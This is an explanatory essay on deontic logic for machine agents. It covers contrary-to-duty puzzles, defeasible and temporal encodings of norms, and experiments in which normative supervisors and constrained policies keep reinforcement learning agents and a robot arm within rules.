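In many contrary-to-duty cases, time passes between the breach and the new duty. Suppose someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday. On Monday, it ought to be that the promiser doesn't apologise on Saturday, since there ought to be nothing to apologise for. On Friday, after breaking the promise, the promiser ought to apologise on Saturday. Both duties are about Saturday, but they don't contradict each other because they hold at different times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic that records both when a duty holds and what time it is about. In this logic, the sentences about the promise are consistent,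 none is redundant, and the pragmatic oddity disappears.

Putting dates on duties also helps to decide when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Someone who decides on Monday to break the promise doesn't yet owe an apology, because they can still keep it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations, and make the actual ones depend partly on what the agent has decided to do. The encyclopedia objects that people could then get rid of an obligation just by intending not to fulfil it. This seems right, and the flaw would be serious in a planning agent, which could cancel its duties by planning to break them.

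The dated treatment fits the library's fine well, because the due date passes before the payment, but it does not fit Forrester's "gentle murder" of 1984. John Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. With *k* for killing and *g* now for killing gently, these sentences are O¬*k*, *k* → O*g* and *k*. The last two give O*g*. Killing someone gently logically implies killing them, so by the principle behind Ross's letter, O*g* implies O*k*. Doe therefore ought to kill his mother, which contradicts O¬*k*.

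Dates don't help here, because Doe breaks the first duty and fulfils the second with the same act. Starting the duty to be gentle slightly earlier, when the killing becomes unavoidable, would mean that the prohibition lapses just before Doe violates it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example with the same feature. Under the regulations for some holiday cottages, there must be no dog, there must be no warning sign if there is no dog, and there must be a warning sign if there is a dog. One cottage has a dog. These statements all concern the same time, and the encyclopedia proves that they are inconsistent in the same logic that handled the promise.

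### "Otherwise a sanction follows"

Alan Ross Anderson tried to define obligation away. Let *s* mean that a sanction is due, and let □ mean "necessarily". Then:

Oα = □(¬α → *s*)

Something is obligatory if its absence necessarily makes a sanction due. Anderson added the assumption that a sanction is not inevitable, ¬□*s*. Stig Kanger independently defined Oα as □(*d* → α), where *d* means "all normative demands are met". The two versions are practically equivalent if *s* is read as "not *d*".

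An attractive consequence of the reduction is that people are obliged to do only what is possible. A world without sanctions is possible, and everything obligatory is true in it, so everything obligatory is possible. But every theorem of standard deontic logic is also a theorem under the reduction, so Chisholm's sentences cause the same problem as before.

Gentle murder clearly shows the problem with having only one symbol for wrongdoing. If killing necessarily makes a sanction due, then so does killing gently. If Doe must kill gently, then doing anything else also makes a sanction due. A sanction is therefore due whatever Doe does, contrary to Anderson's assumption, and the single symbol can't represent that Doe could make things worse.

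It is also doubtful that the reduction explains what an obligation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if *s* means "someone has violated a demand", the definition looks circular. If *s* means that punishment is due, the definition leaves out duties that nobody has the right to enforce. Designers of learning agents often use a numerical penalty for violations, which is similar to the reduction and can have the same problem with repairs.

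### Ranking the worlds

In the late 1960s, Danielsson and Hansson ranked worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Their operator is dyadic, meaning it takes two statements. O(α|β), "α is obligatory given β", is true if α is true in all the best of the worlds where β is true. Plain Oα means that α is true in the best worlds overall.

Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gives a ranking that makes all of Chisholm's sentences true together. Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best world, and tells them but doesn't go in the worst. The other two worlds, one where he goes without telling them and one where he does neither, rank in between. Jones goes in the best world, so O*g* is true. He tells them in the best world where he goes, so O(*t*|*g*) is true. He doesn't tell them in the best world where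 he stays at home, so O(¬*t*|¬*g*) is true. The sentences are independent. For instance, if the two stay-at-home worlds swapped places, sentence 3 would become false and the others would stay true.

The ranking also handles gentle murder, since it doesn't rely on any difference in time. Worlds without killing are best, worlds with a gentle killing come next, and worlds with a brutal killing are worst. Doe ought not to kill, and given that he kills, he ought to kill gently. It doesn't follow that he ought to kill. One odd result of the truth condition is that O(*k*|*k*) is true, so given that Doe kills, it is obligatory that he kills. This obligation is trivial, since it holds only because all the worlds where he kills are worlds where he kills.

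The main drawback is that O(α|β) and β together no longer imply Oα. Parent explains that the treatment of Chisholm's sentences works only because this inference fails. A borrower who ought to pay a fine if late, and is late, cannot conclude "I ought to pay", because there are no fines in the best worlds overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a dilemma, since a conditional duty that never leads to an actual duty is hard to take seriously, but allowing the inference in every case brings the contradictions back. Logics that combine rankings with dates allow the inference once the condition is settled, which is a reasonable answer for the fine but not for the dog.

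A second inference also fails, but this failure is useful because it lets ranked worlds allow for exceptions. O(α|β) doesn't imply O(α|β ∧ γ), so a borrower can owe a fine for returning a book late but owe none if the book is late and the library is closed.

Parent shows that a "best" world can mean one that is at least as good as every other, or one that no other world is better than. Suppose it is pouring with rain, and a borrower can only return a book wet or return it late. If the ranking doesn't compare these two breaches, neither outcome is at least as good as the other. The first definition then gives no best world, so every statement is obligatory because there is no best world in which it is false. Under the second definition, both outcomes are best, and the borrower must return the book either wet or late. The second definition seems much safer for an agent whose norms don't come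 with a complete ranking.

Another option is to write axioms for conditional obligation directly. Carmo and Jones have published several systems of this kind since 1997, and Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd duty from the latest one, using a proof checked by computer in the language Lean. A student called James can get a grade of A, B, C, D or F. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. The derivation then runs as follows:

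1. In both situations, the grade ought to be "A or C".
2. So given that the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
3. An obligation that holds in a wide range of situations still holds in a narrower range, if it is still possible to fulfil. So given that the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. An A is no longer available, so the grade ought to be C.

James must therefore get a C when a B is possible. The third step seems to be the mistake. It fails if the worlds are ranked, because the best remaining grade is B, which is not "A or C". Kjos-Hanssen also proves that in the strongest version of the 1997 system, every model is either trivial or has exactly one forbidden world and no obligation except to avoid it, so that version could not represent a library with four rules.

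### Compensation chains

Paying a fine is supposed to make up for returning a book late, whereas killing gently doesn't make up for murder. A ranking of worlds treats the two cases alike. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced a connective, ⊗, for duties that repair a breach. In the chain

return on time ⊗ pay the fine

the borrower must first of all return the book on time. If the facts show that this hasn't happened, the borrower must pay the fine. A chain can have further links, such as losing the right to borrow if the fine isn't paid, and each comes into force when the one before it fails.

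Under a chain, a borrower who keeps the book past its due date and pays the fine has committed a breach and then repaired it. If the duty is instead "return on time or pay", the same borrower has done nothing wrong, and the fine is the price of a longer loan. A chain can therefore represent the difference between a penalty and a price, which the learning agent in Arnold and colleagues' shop could not.

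In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use a chain to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube around a grid. The cube must stay out of the centre cell, and if it gets in, it must leave. They chose a logic with such chains because it allows an agent to break a first obligation and still remain within the law. A chain would therefore be the wrong tool for gentle murder, since someone who murdered gently would remain within the law. That case needs a separate rule with its own trigger.

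### Rules, priorities and defeaters

Defeasible deontic logic, which supplies the rules for the robot arm, was designed for legal reasoning. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation that makes some rules stronger than others. The rules come in several kinds:

- A strict rule, written →, has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule, written ⇒, supports its conclusion unless something defeats it.
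- A defeater, written ⇝, can block the opposite conclusion but can't establish its own.

Some rules establish facts and others establish obligations. To derive a conclusion defeasibly, a theorem prover first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions all hold. It then checks that every rule and defeater for the opposite conclusion fails, either because one of its conditions can't be established or because a stronger rule for the original conclusion overrides it. The opposite conclusion must also not follow from facts and strict rules alone.

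Suppose the library's fourth clause means that nobody owes a fine if the library was closed on the due date. The clauses about returning the book and paying the fine then become:

- *r*₁: borrowed ⇒ O(on time)
- *r*₂: borrowed, due date past, not on time → late
- *r*₃: late ⇒ O(pay)
- *r*₄: late, closed ⇝ O(¬pay)

Rule *r*₂ is a constitutive norm that defines what counts as being late. Suppose a borrower has not returned a book by the due date, and the library was open that day.

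1. *r*₁ applies and nothing opposes it, so O(on time) follows. The book was not on time, so the borrower has violated this obligation.
2. *r*₂ applies, so the borrower is late.
3. *r*₃ applies. Its only opponent is *r*₄, which fails because the library wasn't closed.
4. O(pay) follows.

Now suppose the library was closed. The first two steps are the same. At the third, *r*₄ also applies, and no stronger rule supports paying, so O(pay) doesn't follow. O(¬pay) doesn't follow either, because a defeater can only block conclusions. The borrower doesn't have to pay, but isn't forbidden to. If *r*₄ were a defeasible rule with priority over *r*₃, it would forbid paying, which is surely not what the library intended.

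Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If the library has a return box outside, the closure is a poor excuse for a late return. Without rewriting the earlier rules, the library can add *r*₅: late, closed, return box ⇒ O(pay), and make it stronger than *r*₄. When all three conditions hold, *r*₅ overrides the defeater and the fine is due again.

Ordinary logic can give the same verdicts with the rule "if the book is late, and the library was open or had a return box, then pay". But the formula would grow with each exception, and an agent would have to prove that the library was open or had a return box before concluding that it owed a fine. With defeasible rules, the agent can conclude that it owes the fine if nothing shows that the library was closed. The risk is that a borrower will be fined when the library was closed but nobody recorded it.

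The derivation also separates violation from defeat. After the closure, the duty to pay is defeated, so nobody can violate it. But *r*₄ excuses only the fine, so the duty to return the book on time is still in force, and the borrower has violated it. To excuse the lateness too, the library would need a defeater against *r*₁. Daniel Bonevac's defeasible treatment of Chisholm's problem blurs this distinction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Bonevac's logic, once someone breaks a promise, the duty not to apologise can no longer be derived, as if an exception had removed it.

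### Weak and strong permission

Permission in standard deontic logic is weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. The library's terms contain no rule about reading in the bath, so a borrower may do it as long as the book stays dry. Strong permission requires a norm that explicitly allows the act, usually as an exception to another norm. For example, *r*₄ gives a borrower who finds the library closed strong permission not to pay.

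Weak and strong permissions behave differently when the rules change. If the library bans reading in the bath, a weak permission to do so disappears, since it consisted only of the lack of a ban. A strong permission remains and conflicts with the new prohibition, so the normative system needs a priority to decide between them.

In standard deontic logic, every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, even if no authority has ever considered it. Von Wright objected in 1968 that real normative systems seem to have gaps, where nobody has commanded, prohibited or permitted an act.

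Permissions stated with "or" also pose a puzzle. A host who says "you may sleep on the sofa bed or in the guest room" seems to permit each option. In standard deontic logic, however, P(α ∨ β) implies neither Pα nor Pβ. Adding a principle that it implies both would make one permission permit everything, because Pα already implies P(α ∨ β) for any β. An agent that learns such a permission would do better to store it as two separate permissions.

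### A theorem prover beside a learning agent

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori connected defeasible deontic logic to a trained reinforcement learning agent through a normative supervisor, a separate module that checks the agent's actions. At each step, the supervisor turns the propositions true in the current state into facts, adds the norms as rules and runs the theorem prover SPINdle. It then removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor keeps the actions that conflict with the fewest rules.

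Researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. Violations became rare, and the remaining ones all occurred in states where no compliant action was available. The agent had learned to play without the norms, so it had not learned to avoid these states. A self-driving car with the same design might drive down a one-way street to a private road, where it can only trespass or reverse illegally. In a smaller version of the game, the supervisor also made the agent win far less often.

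Using the supervisor's verdicts during training is the obvious remedy, but at first it failed for contrary-to-duty obligations. In one simulation, a merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack in one, negotiate by giving up its goods. The only route to market runs through a dangerous area, so, as in gentle murder, the merchant is still violating the first norm when the second applies. When the supervisor was consulted at every step, the merchant negotiated. When the verdicts were used only in training, with one fixed penalty for any non-compliant action, it fought. Fighting let it keep its goods and carried the same penalty as negotiating, although it broke two norms instead of one. Anderson's single symbol *s* has the same weakness. Counting the violations for each action, and using the count to choose between otherwise equally compliant actions, made the merchant negotiate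 again.

The other difficulty was computing time. A single call to the prover is fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, but training can take millions of steps, and each one needed a call. A later version therefore calculates the number of violations in advance for every action and every combination of relevant propositions, and stores the results in a table for the agent to look up. This made training much faster, but each extra proposition can double the size of the table.

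### Legal reasoning over a learned world model

The supervisor received its propositions from the simulation, so they were always correct. Waldner and colleagues instead use camera images to give their robot arm information about the scene. A world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions, estimates what each possible push would do. Smaller trained components called probes then extract the cube's position and the colour of a sign from the network's internal representation, and these readings serve as the facts for the defeasible rules. The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes, chooses one, carries out its first push, and plans again.

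The cube starts in one cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the opposite cell. The centre cell is off-limits, but a higher-priority rule permits entry when a sign is green. To turn the sign green, the cube must visit a yellow cell without having passed through the centre. If it has passed through the centre, the sign turns red and the cube may not move. The red sign creates an obligation to be in the centre, alongside the existing obligation to stay out. Each obligation yields a weak permission, and a further rule forbids movement when both entering and staying out are permitted. This rule would be strange elsewhere, because in the traditional scheme an act that one may do or omit is simply optional.

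Waldner and colleagues compared several agents over 400 runs each. An agent that ignored the rules almost always reached the goal but complied in only about 11 per cent of runs. The "social" agent discarded every push that it predicted would break a rule. It complied in 64.7 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 66.2 per cent. A "deviant" agent counted each violation as a loss of half a cell's width of progress. It usually reached the goal and complied in roughly 45 per cent of runs, much as one would expect of an agent that will break a rule when the progress gained outweighs the penalty.

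The exception worked as intended. The social agent moved the cube into the centre on 7.4 per cent of possible occasions when the centre was forbidden, and on 53.5 per cent when the sign was green. The reasoning was also fast, taking 16.6 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push. The experiment didn't include an agent governed by rules in a simpler language, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from defeasible deontic logic.

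Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception. An agent that followed the same rules but received the cube's true position complied in 93 per cent of runs. With a safety margin around the predicted position, the social agent complied in 88.7 per cent of runs and reached the goal more often.

Mistaken perception did the most harm to the compensation chain. The duty to leave the centre cell came into force 129 times for the social agent, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so the agent was repairing violations it had not committed. Any contrary-to-duty norm is exposed to this problem, because a breach triggers it and someone has to detect that breach correctly.

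In a second experiment, the researchers cancelled any green sign partway through each run and added a rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been allowed there until then. Under the duty to leave, it was out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

The last difficulty was deciding what "in the centre cell" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the social agent's runs under different readings of the prohibition. The agent complied in 65.5 per cent of runs when no part of the cube could enter the cell at any point along its path, and in 97.8 per cent when the cube was only barred from coming to rest with its midpoint in the cell. The formal rule is the same under both readings, so the engineers who connected it to the robot had to choose between them.

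## Whether temporal logic can state a norm

Compliance specifications in temporal logic only sort traces into compliant and non-compliant, whereas defeasible deontic logic uses a set of rules to derive which duties are in force. Engineers would prefer temporal logic to be enough because they already have excellent tools for it. Model checking, which automatically tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a temporal formula, earned its pioneers the 2007 Turing Award. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) suggests that this success is one reason so many researchers write norms in temporal logic, and argues that linear temporal logic (LTL) may not suit real norms.

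### A privacy act in four formulas

The argument uses an invented Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

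The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they don't overlap.

Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information on the same day, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the illegal collection of personal information but doesn't permit it, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. Because the company had no permission to collect personal information, the ban in Section 3 still applied, and the company broke it by collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

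Governatori writes the Act in LTL by treating a prohibition as a maintenance obligation, so "α is prohibited" becomes G¬α. Replacing O with G also replaces P with F, because P stands for ¬O¬ and F is equivalent to ¬G¬. As a result, "α is permitted" becomes "α will eventually happen".

Section 2 is harder to formalise. A breach of the first prohibition cannot be written as G¬personal ∧ personal, because this is a contradiction and a duty with that trigger would never come into force. Governatori therefore defines a temporal version of the compensation operator ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds at every step, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds then or later. LTL has no priorities between rules, so the exception for court orders goes into the condition of the prohibition.

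The company's run is {personal, medical}, {destroy}, followed by steps where nothing happens. The proposition "order" is never true. All four of Governatori's formulas are true of this run:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without an order, collecting personal information is prohibited, and destroying it compensates for a breach. | The company destroys the information after collecting it. |
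| order → F personal | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted. | There is no order. |
| G¬personal → G¬medical | If collecting personal information is prohibited, so is collecting medical information. | The company does collect personal information, so the "if" part is false. |
| F personal → F medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. | The company collects both. |

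The run therefore counts as compliant, although the company broke Section 3.

The translation also fails in simpler cases. If a company obtains a court order and never uses it, the second formula is false, so the formula turns a permission into a duty. If a company has no order on Monday, obtains one on Tuesday and then lawfully collects personal information, the first formula is false on Monday, because G¬personal rules out collection forever, not just while there is no order.

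### Sorting the runs directly

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox comes from a bad translation. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so formulas that equate them were bound to go wrong. They leave permission out and describe the runs themselves, using three formulas of ordinary LTL:

| Class | Formula |
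|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

A weakly compliant run contains at least one illegal collection of personal information, and the company makes up for every one of them.

Alechina and colleagues state that every run belongs to exactly one class, and this is easy to check. The negation of the third formula is

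G(¬order → ¬medical) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy)

so the runs that are not violating are those that satisfy both parts. They divide into two groups, according to whether the company ever collects personal information without an order. If it does, F(¬order ∧ personal) is true, and the three conditions together are the formula for weak compliance. If it doesn't, the requirement to destroy the information never applies. All that remains is that the company collects neither kind of information at any step without an order, which is the formula for full compliance.

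The company's run is violating, as it should be, because "medical" is true and "order" is false at the first step.

The formulas are still somewhat rough, in two ways that are straightforward to repair. Alechina and colleagues note that "¬read U destroyed" would express Section 2 better than "F destroy", since the company must destroy the information before accessing it. They add that a real law would set a time limit.

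### What the formulas leave out

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. In the 2014 note, he accepts that someone could collect all the lawful runs and find formulas to describe them, but he calls such "ex post" analysis useless because people would first have to work out which norms hold at which times and which runs break them. The formulas would merely record their verdicts. He adds that a system will always pass a test against formulas derived from that system.

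Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act, not from any company's system, so a company could fail the test and the point about testing doesn't apply to them. Governatori is still right that a person did the legal reasoning. Section 3 makes one permission depend on another, but the three formulas contain no permissions. They contain "order" instead, because someone worked out that only a court order makes it permissible to collect personal information.

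Suppose the legislature amends the law to also permit people to collect personal information with the written consent of the person concerned. In a rule-based system, this is one new permission, and Section 3 then permits them to collect medical information too, without any further change. In the LTL version, someone has to notice this consequence and replace "order" with "order ∨ consent" throughout.

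The two sides are arguing about different tasks. Alechina and colleagues are right if the task is to classify runs, since LTL classifies every run under the Act correctly. But the three formulas presuppose which norms are in force, so Governatori is right if the task is to work that out from the rules. The original paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, as Governatori observes, so it isn't evidence against temporal logic in particular. If a compensated breach still counts as a legal state of affairs, and an act is permitted when it occurs in at least one legal state, then the breach counts as permitted. *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) offers an alternative that adds time to the logic of compensation chains.

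In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the distinction precise. They call a formula that is true of exactly the compliant runs an implicit representation of a norm. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves like O, and they prove that no such operator exists:

1. Suppose that an LTL formula means "*p* is obligatory" and is true of exactly the runs that comply.
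2. Take any run that complies with the obligation. The formula is true of it.
3. The negation of the formula then means "*p* is not obligatory", which is a permission.
4. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation is also true of the run in step 2.
5. A formula and its negation can't both be true of the same run.

The proof requires truth to match compliance for both permissions and obligations, which seems reasonable for any operator meant to behave like O.

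They also automate the reasoning that Governatori expected people to do by hand. Their algorithm passes each possible combination of atomic propositions, as a list of facts, to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. If the prover derives an obligation that the facts don't fulfil, the combination is bad. The LTL specification is that no bad combination ever occurs. With *n* propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations to check, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training. After an amendment, a program could recompute the formula. This makes Governatori's objection much weaker in practice, but it also partly supports the objection, because the reasoning still takes place in deontic logic and LTL stores the result.

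One of their tests has the same structure as Section 3. In the trading game described earlier, an environmentally friendly merchant may pick up wood only if it isn't already carrying any, and if it is permitted to pick up wood, it is also permitted to fell a tree. The best route allowed by the computed formula matched the merchant's behaviour under the normative supervisor. (The researchers chose the route by hand, because the software for enforcing such formulas was still under development.)

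The formula was too broad in one respect. Its propositions describe states, so it can only represent felling a tree as being at a tree now and at cut wood next. Walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has cut wood fits the same description, so the formula would also forbid that walk whenever the merchant was carrying wood.

### A prohibition and its repair in one formula

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a deeper problem. In LTL, the merchant's duties to stay out of danger and to unload its goods if bandits attack it there are:

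- G¬danger
- G((danger ∧ attacked) → unload)

If the first formula is true of a run, "danger" is false at every step. Then "danger ∧ attacked" is also false at every step, so the conditional in the second formula is always true. The first formula therefore entails the second, and their conjunction is equivalent to G¬danger alone. The duty to unload has no effect, so a merchant that enters danger fails the test whether it unloads or fights.

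Neufeld and colleagues prove this for any prohibition or obligation paired with a duty that arises from its violation. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the opposite happens if the test is weak compliance, which excuses a breach when the agent fulfils the resulting duty. The prohibition then disappears and only the duty to unload remains. Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the information makes up for collecting it. It doesn't suit gentle murder, and neither does a compensation chain.

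Both versions failed in the game, where the merchant has to pass through one dangerous area but can avoid a second. The merchant could never leave its home area under the full specification, and its best route under the weak one went through both dangerous areas. The normative supervisor produced the intended behaviour.

Sorting runs into three classes, like those for the Privacy Act, would not solve this problem. The merchant's best achievable run is only weakly compliant, and a run with an unnecessary second trip into danger would fall in the same class. A separate penalty for each norm distinguishes the two runs.

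### Choice and branching time

An LTL formula describes a single run, but what someone ought to do also depends on what else they could have done. STIT ("seeing to it that") logics therefore represent time as a tree. The points where the future can branch are called moments, and a complete path through the tree is called a history. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the possible histories into groups, one for each action. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the group for the action it chooses.

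For example, suppose a borrower can carry a book to the library, which is certain to get it there on time, or post it, which may not. If the borrower posts the book and it happens to arrive on time, the borrower still did not see to it that the book was back on time. A trace that records only when the book came back can't distinguish this case from one in which the borrower carried it.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine this account of choice with operators for "next", "until" and obligation. At each moment, at least one of an agent's possible actions is marked as allowed. An agent ought to see to it that φ if every allowed action guarantees φ. Which actions are allowed depends only on what has happened so far, so what agents do now can change their later duties but not their present ones. Rong and Ding prove that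 their axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived from them, and that an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid.

Since obligation is an operator of the language, it can appear inside a temporal formula. Rong and Ding give the example of someone who borrows money and must pay interest every year until they repay the loan. With [*b*] for "the borrower sees to it that", this is

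O[*b*] interest U repaid

The plain LTL formula "interest U repaid" is false if the borrower misses a single payment. The formula with the obligation operator O can remain true, because a missed payment violates the duty without ending it.

Section 3 of the Privacy Act also becomes easy to write. With [*c*] for "the company sees to it that", it is

G(¬P[*c*] personal → O[*c*] ¬medical)

Section 1 makes it obligatory not to collect personal information when there is no order, so ¬P[*c*] personal is true on the day of the collection. The company therefore ought not to collect medical information, but it does. The paradox disappears because whether an act is permitted depends on which actions are allowed and not on what the company does later. But the logic has no priorities between rules, so rule writers still have to write each exception into the conditions.

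### Deriving obligations from the value of options

Rong and Ding take the allowed actions as given. Another approach, developed by John Horty, derives obligations from the value of the agent's options. A well-known puzzle shows why the agent's knowledge matters in this approach. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills one miner. If the value of an outcome is the number of survivors and both shafts are equally likely, blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has an expected value of 9. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, even though doing so is certain not to produce the best outcome. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale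 (2026) builds a logic in which an agent ought to perform the action with the highest expected value given what it knows, so the rescuers' obligation changes if they learn where the miners are.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply the same idea to learning agents. The value of an action *K* at a moment *m* is

Q(*K*) = Σ Pr(*m′* | *m*) · max Q(*K′*)

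where the sum covers the moments *m′* that *K* can lead to, and the maximum covers the actions *K′* available at *m′*. An agent ought to see to it that φ if all the actions with the highest value guarantee φ. When the tree comes from a Markov decision process, these are the same actions that a standard reinforcement learner would choose.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's worked example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first has an expected value of 7.5. The second leads to another choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble with an expected value of 6.8, so it is worth 7. The first action is better, so the agent ought to bring about whatever that action guarantees. If the certain 7 were a 10, the second action would be best, but it would not by itself guarantee the 10, since the agent could still choose the gamble. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define strategic obligations, which concern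 what an agent guarantees by following its best policy from then on.

In this logic, an agent can have an obligation and fail to meet it, so the logic can state contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation is violated, without making them trivial. For example, a simulated drone in high winds ought to move to a checkpoint, and if it slips north instead, it ought to return to the start and try again. To check the second obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas force the drone north and compute what its best policy guarantees from there.

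The approach has a serious weakness as an account of norms, because bad values produce bad obligations. If the agent in Arnold and colleagues' shop example derived its obligations from its reward, it would be obliged to steal whenever it was unlikely to get caught.

The drone has a similar problem. Its reward favours the shortest route to a hospital, but its designers want it to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The drone has no such obligation under the logic's definition, because its best policy doesn't avoid the playground. The designers have to impose the requirement from outside and then change the policy to meet it. This reduced the drone's expected reward from 142 to almost 120.

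### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate the reward that represents an agent's mission from a second, unstated reward that represents what the agent ought to do. Nobody has to write down the second reward, because the designer states the obligation in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts probability thresholds on temporal formulas. For example, Pr≥0.85(¬hazard U goal) means that the agent has at least an 85 per cent chance of reaching the goal without meeting a hazard first.

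The task is to find the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy the constraint. For a constraint Pr≥λ(φ U ψ), the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. Compute *x*(*s*), the probability of satisfying φ U ψ from each state *s* under the current policy.
3. At the state under consideration, calculate for each action the average of *x* over the states it may lead to. Keep the actions for which this average is at least λ. (If φ U ψ is already impossible to satisfy from that state, keep them all.)
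4. Among the remaining actions, switch to the one with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.
5. Move to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

An optional setting ε makes the algorithm choose a random permitted action some of the time, so that it can escape from poor solutions.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that, when ε is zero, the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and can't be improved by a change at any single state without violating the constraint. This is only a local optimum, since changing the policy at several states together might do better.

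The proof also seems to have a gap, because step 3 assumes that the agent will follow the old policy after the new action. Suppose a robot in a corridor must eventually reach a desk, and its current policy takes it straight there. From a nearby café, the policy leads back to the corridor and then to the desk, so going to the café passes the check with a probability of 1. If the café carries a reward and the desk doesn't, the algorithm switches the corridor action to "go to the café". The robot then walks back and forth between the corridor and the café and never reaches the desk. Recomputing the probability after each switch, and undoing any switch that breaks the constraint, would prevent this.

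Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small decision processes, with four and six states, where they could find the true optimum by trying every policy. Without random exploration (ε = 0), the algorithm found the optimum in the smaller one but got stuck in the larger one, which represents a robot on a grid. When the constraint required only reaching a certain state, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy was worth 78.71. Random exploration helped, but when the constraint required reaching a goal without meeting a hazard, the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs at the best setting. The tests show that the idea can work on toy problems, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on realistic ones.

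The method makes very little use of the deontic logic. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that their theorem and its proof don't use the parts of the framework specific to STIT. They also point out a circularity. Obligations are supposed to follow from what is best, but a designer needs a criterion to decide which histories are best, and the natural criterion is a logical formula stating the obligation. In practice, the algorithm takes a PCTL formula and sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, much as Alechina and colleagues sort runs.

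### What a learner of acceptable runs lacks

A learner that infers a temporal formula from behaviour is also trying to sort runs into lawful and unlawful. That may be enough for an agent that only has to stay within fixed rules. But even a learner that recovered the three formulas for the Privacy Act perfectly couldn't distinguish the Act from a variant in which Section 3 reads "nobody may collect medical information without a court order", because the same runs are lawful under both. If the legislature then allowed people to consent to the collection of their personal information, the new permission would extend to medical information under the original Act but not under the variant, and the learner would have no basis for choosing between them.

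Contrary-to-duty obligations are even harder to learn from good behaviour. The fully compliant runs are the same whether or not the merchant's prohibition comes with a duty to unload, so a learner that sees only merchants who stay out of danger gets no evidence about that duty. It would have to see some merchants enter danger and how they or others responded.

The reasons behind a verdict also help people find mistakes. In the robot-arm experiment, Waldner and colleagues logged every verdict with the rule and facts behind it. By comparing the log with the cube's true position, they could tell whether a failure came from the robot's perception or its reasoning. They could not have known which part to repair from a formula that only classified the run as violating.

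## From a formula to an agent's memory and reward

To tell the early library borrower from the late one on day 16, an agent needs the relevant history in its state. If the norms are written in LTLf, a program can add that history automatically. It translates each formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's current memory state to the agent's state. An automaton is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them.

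### An automaton for the return clause

The violation specification of the return clause is F(borrow ∧ (¬back U due)). Its automaton has three memory states:

```
          borrow                due
  idle -----------> pending -----------> violated
    ^                  |
    |                  |
    +------------------+
       back before due
```

Each day, the automaton takes the set of propositions true that day and moves as follows:

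| Memory state | "due" is true | "back" is true, "due" is not | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
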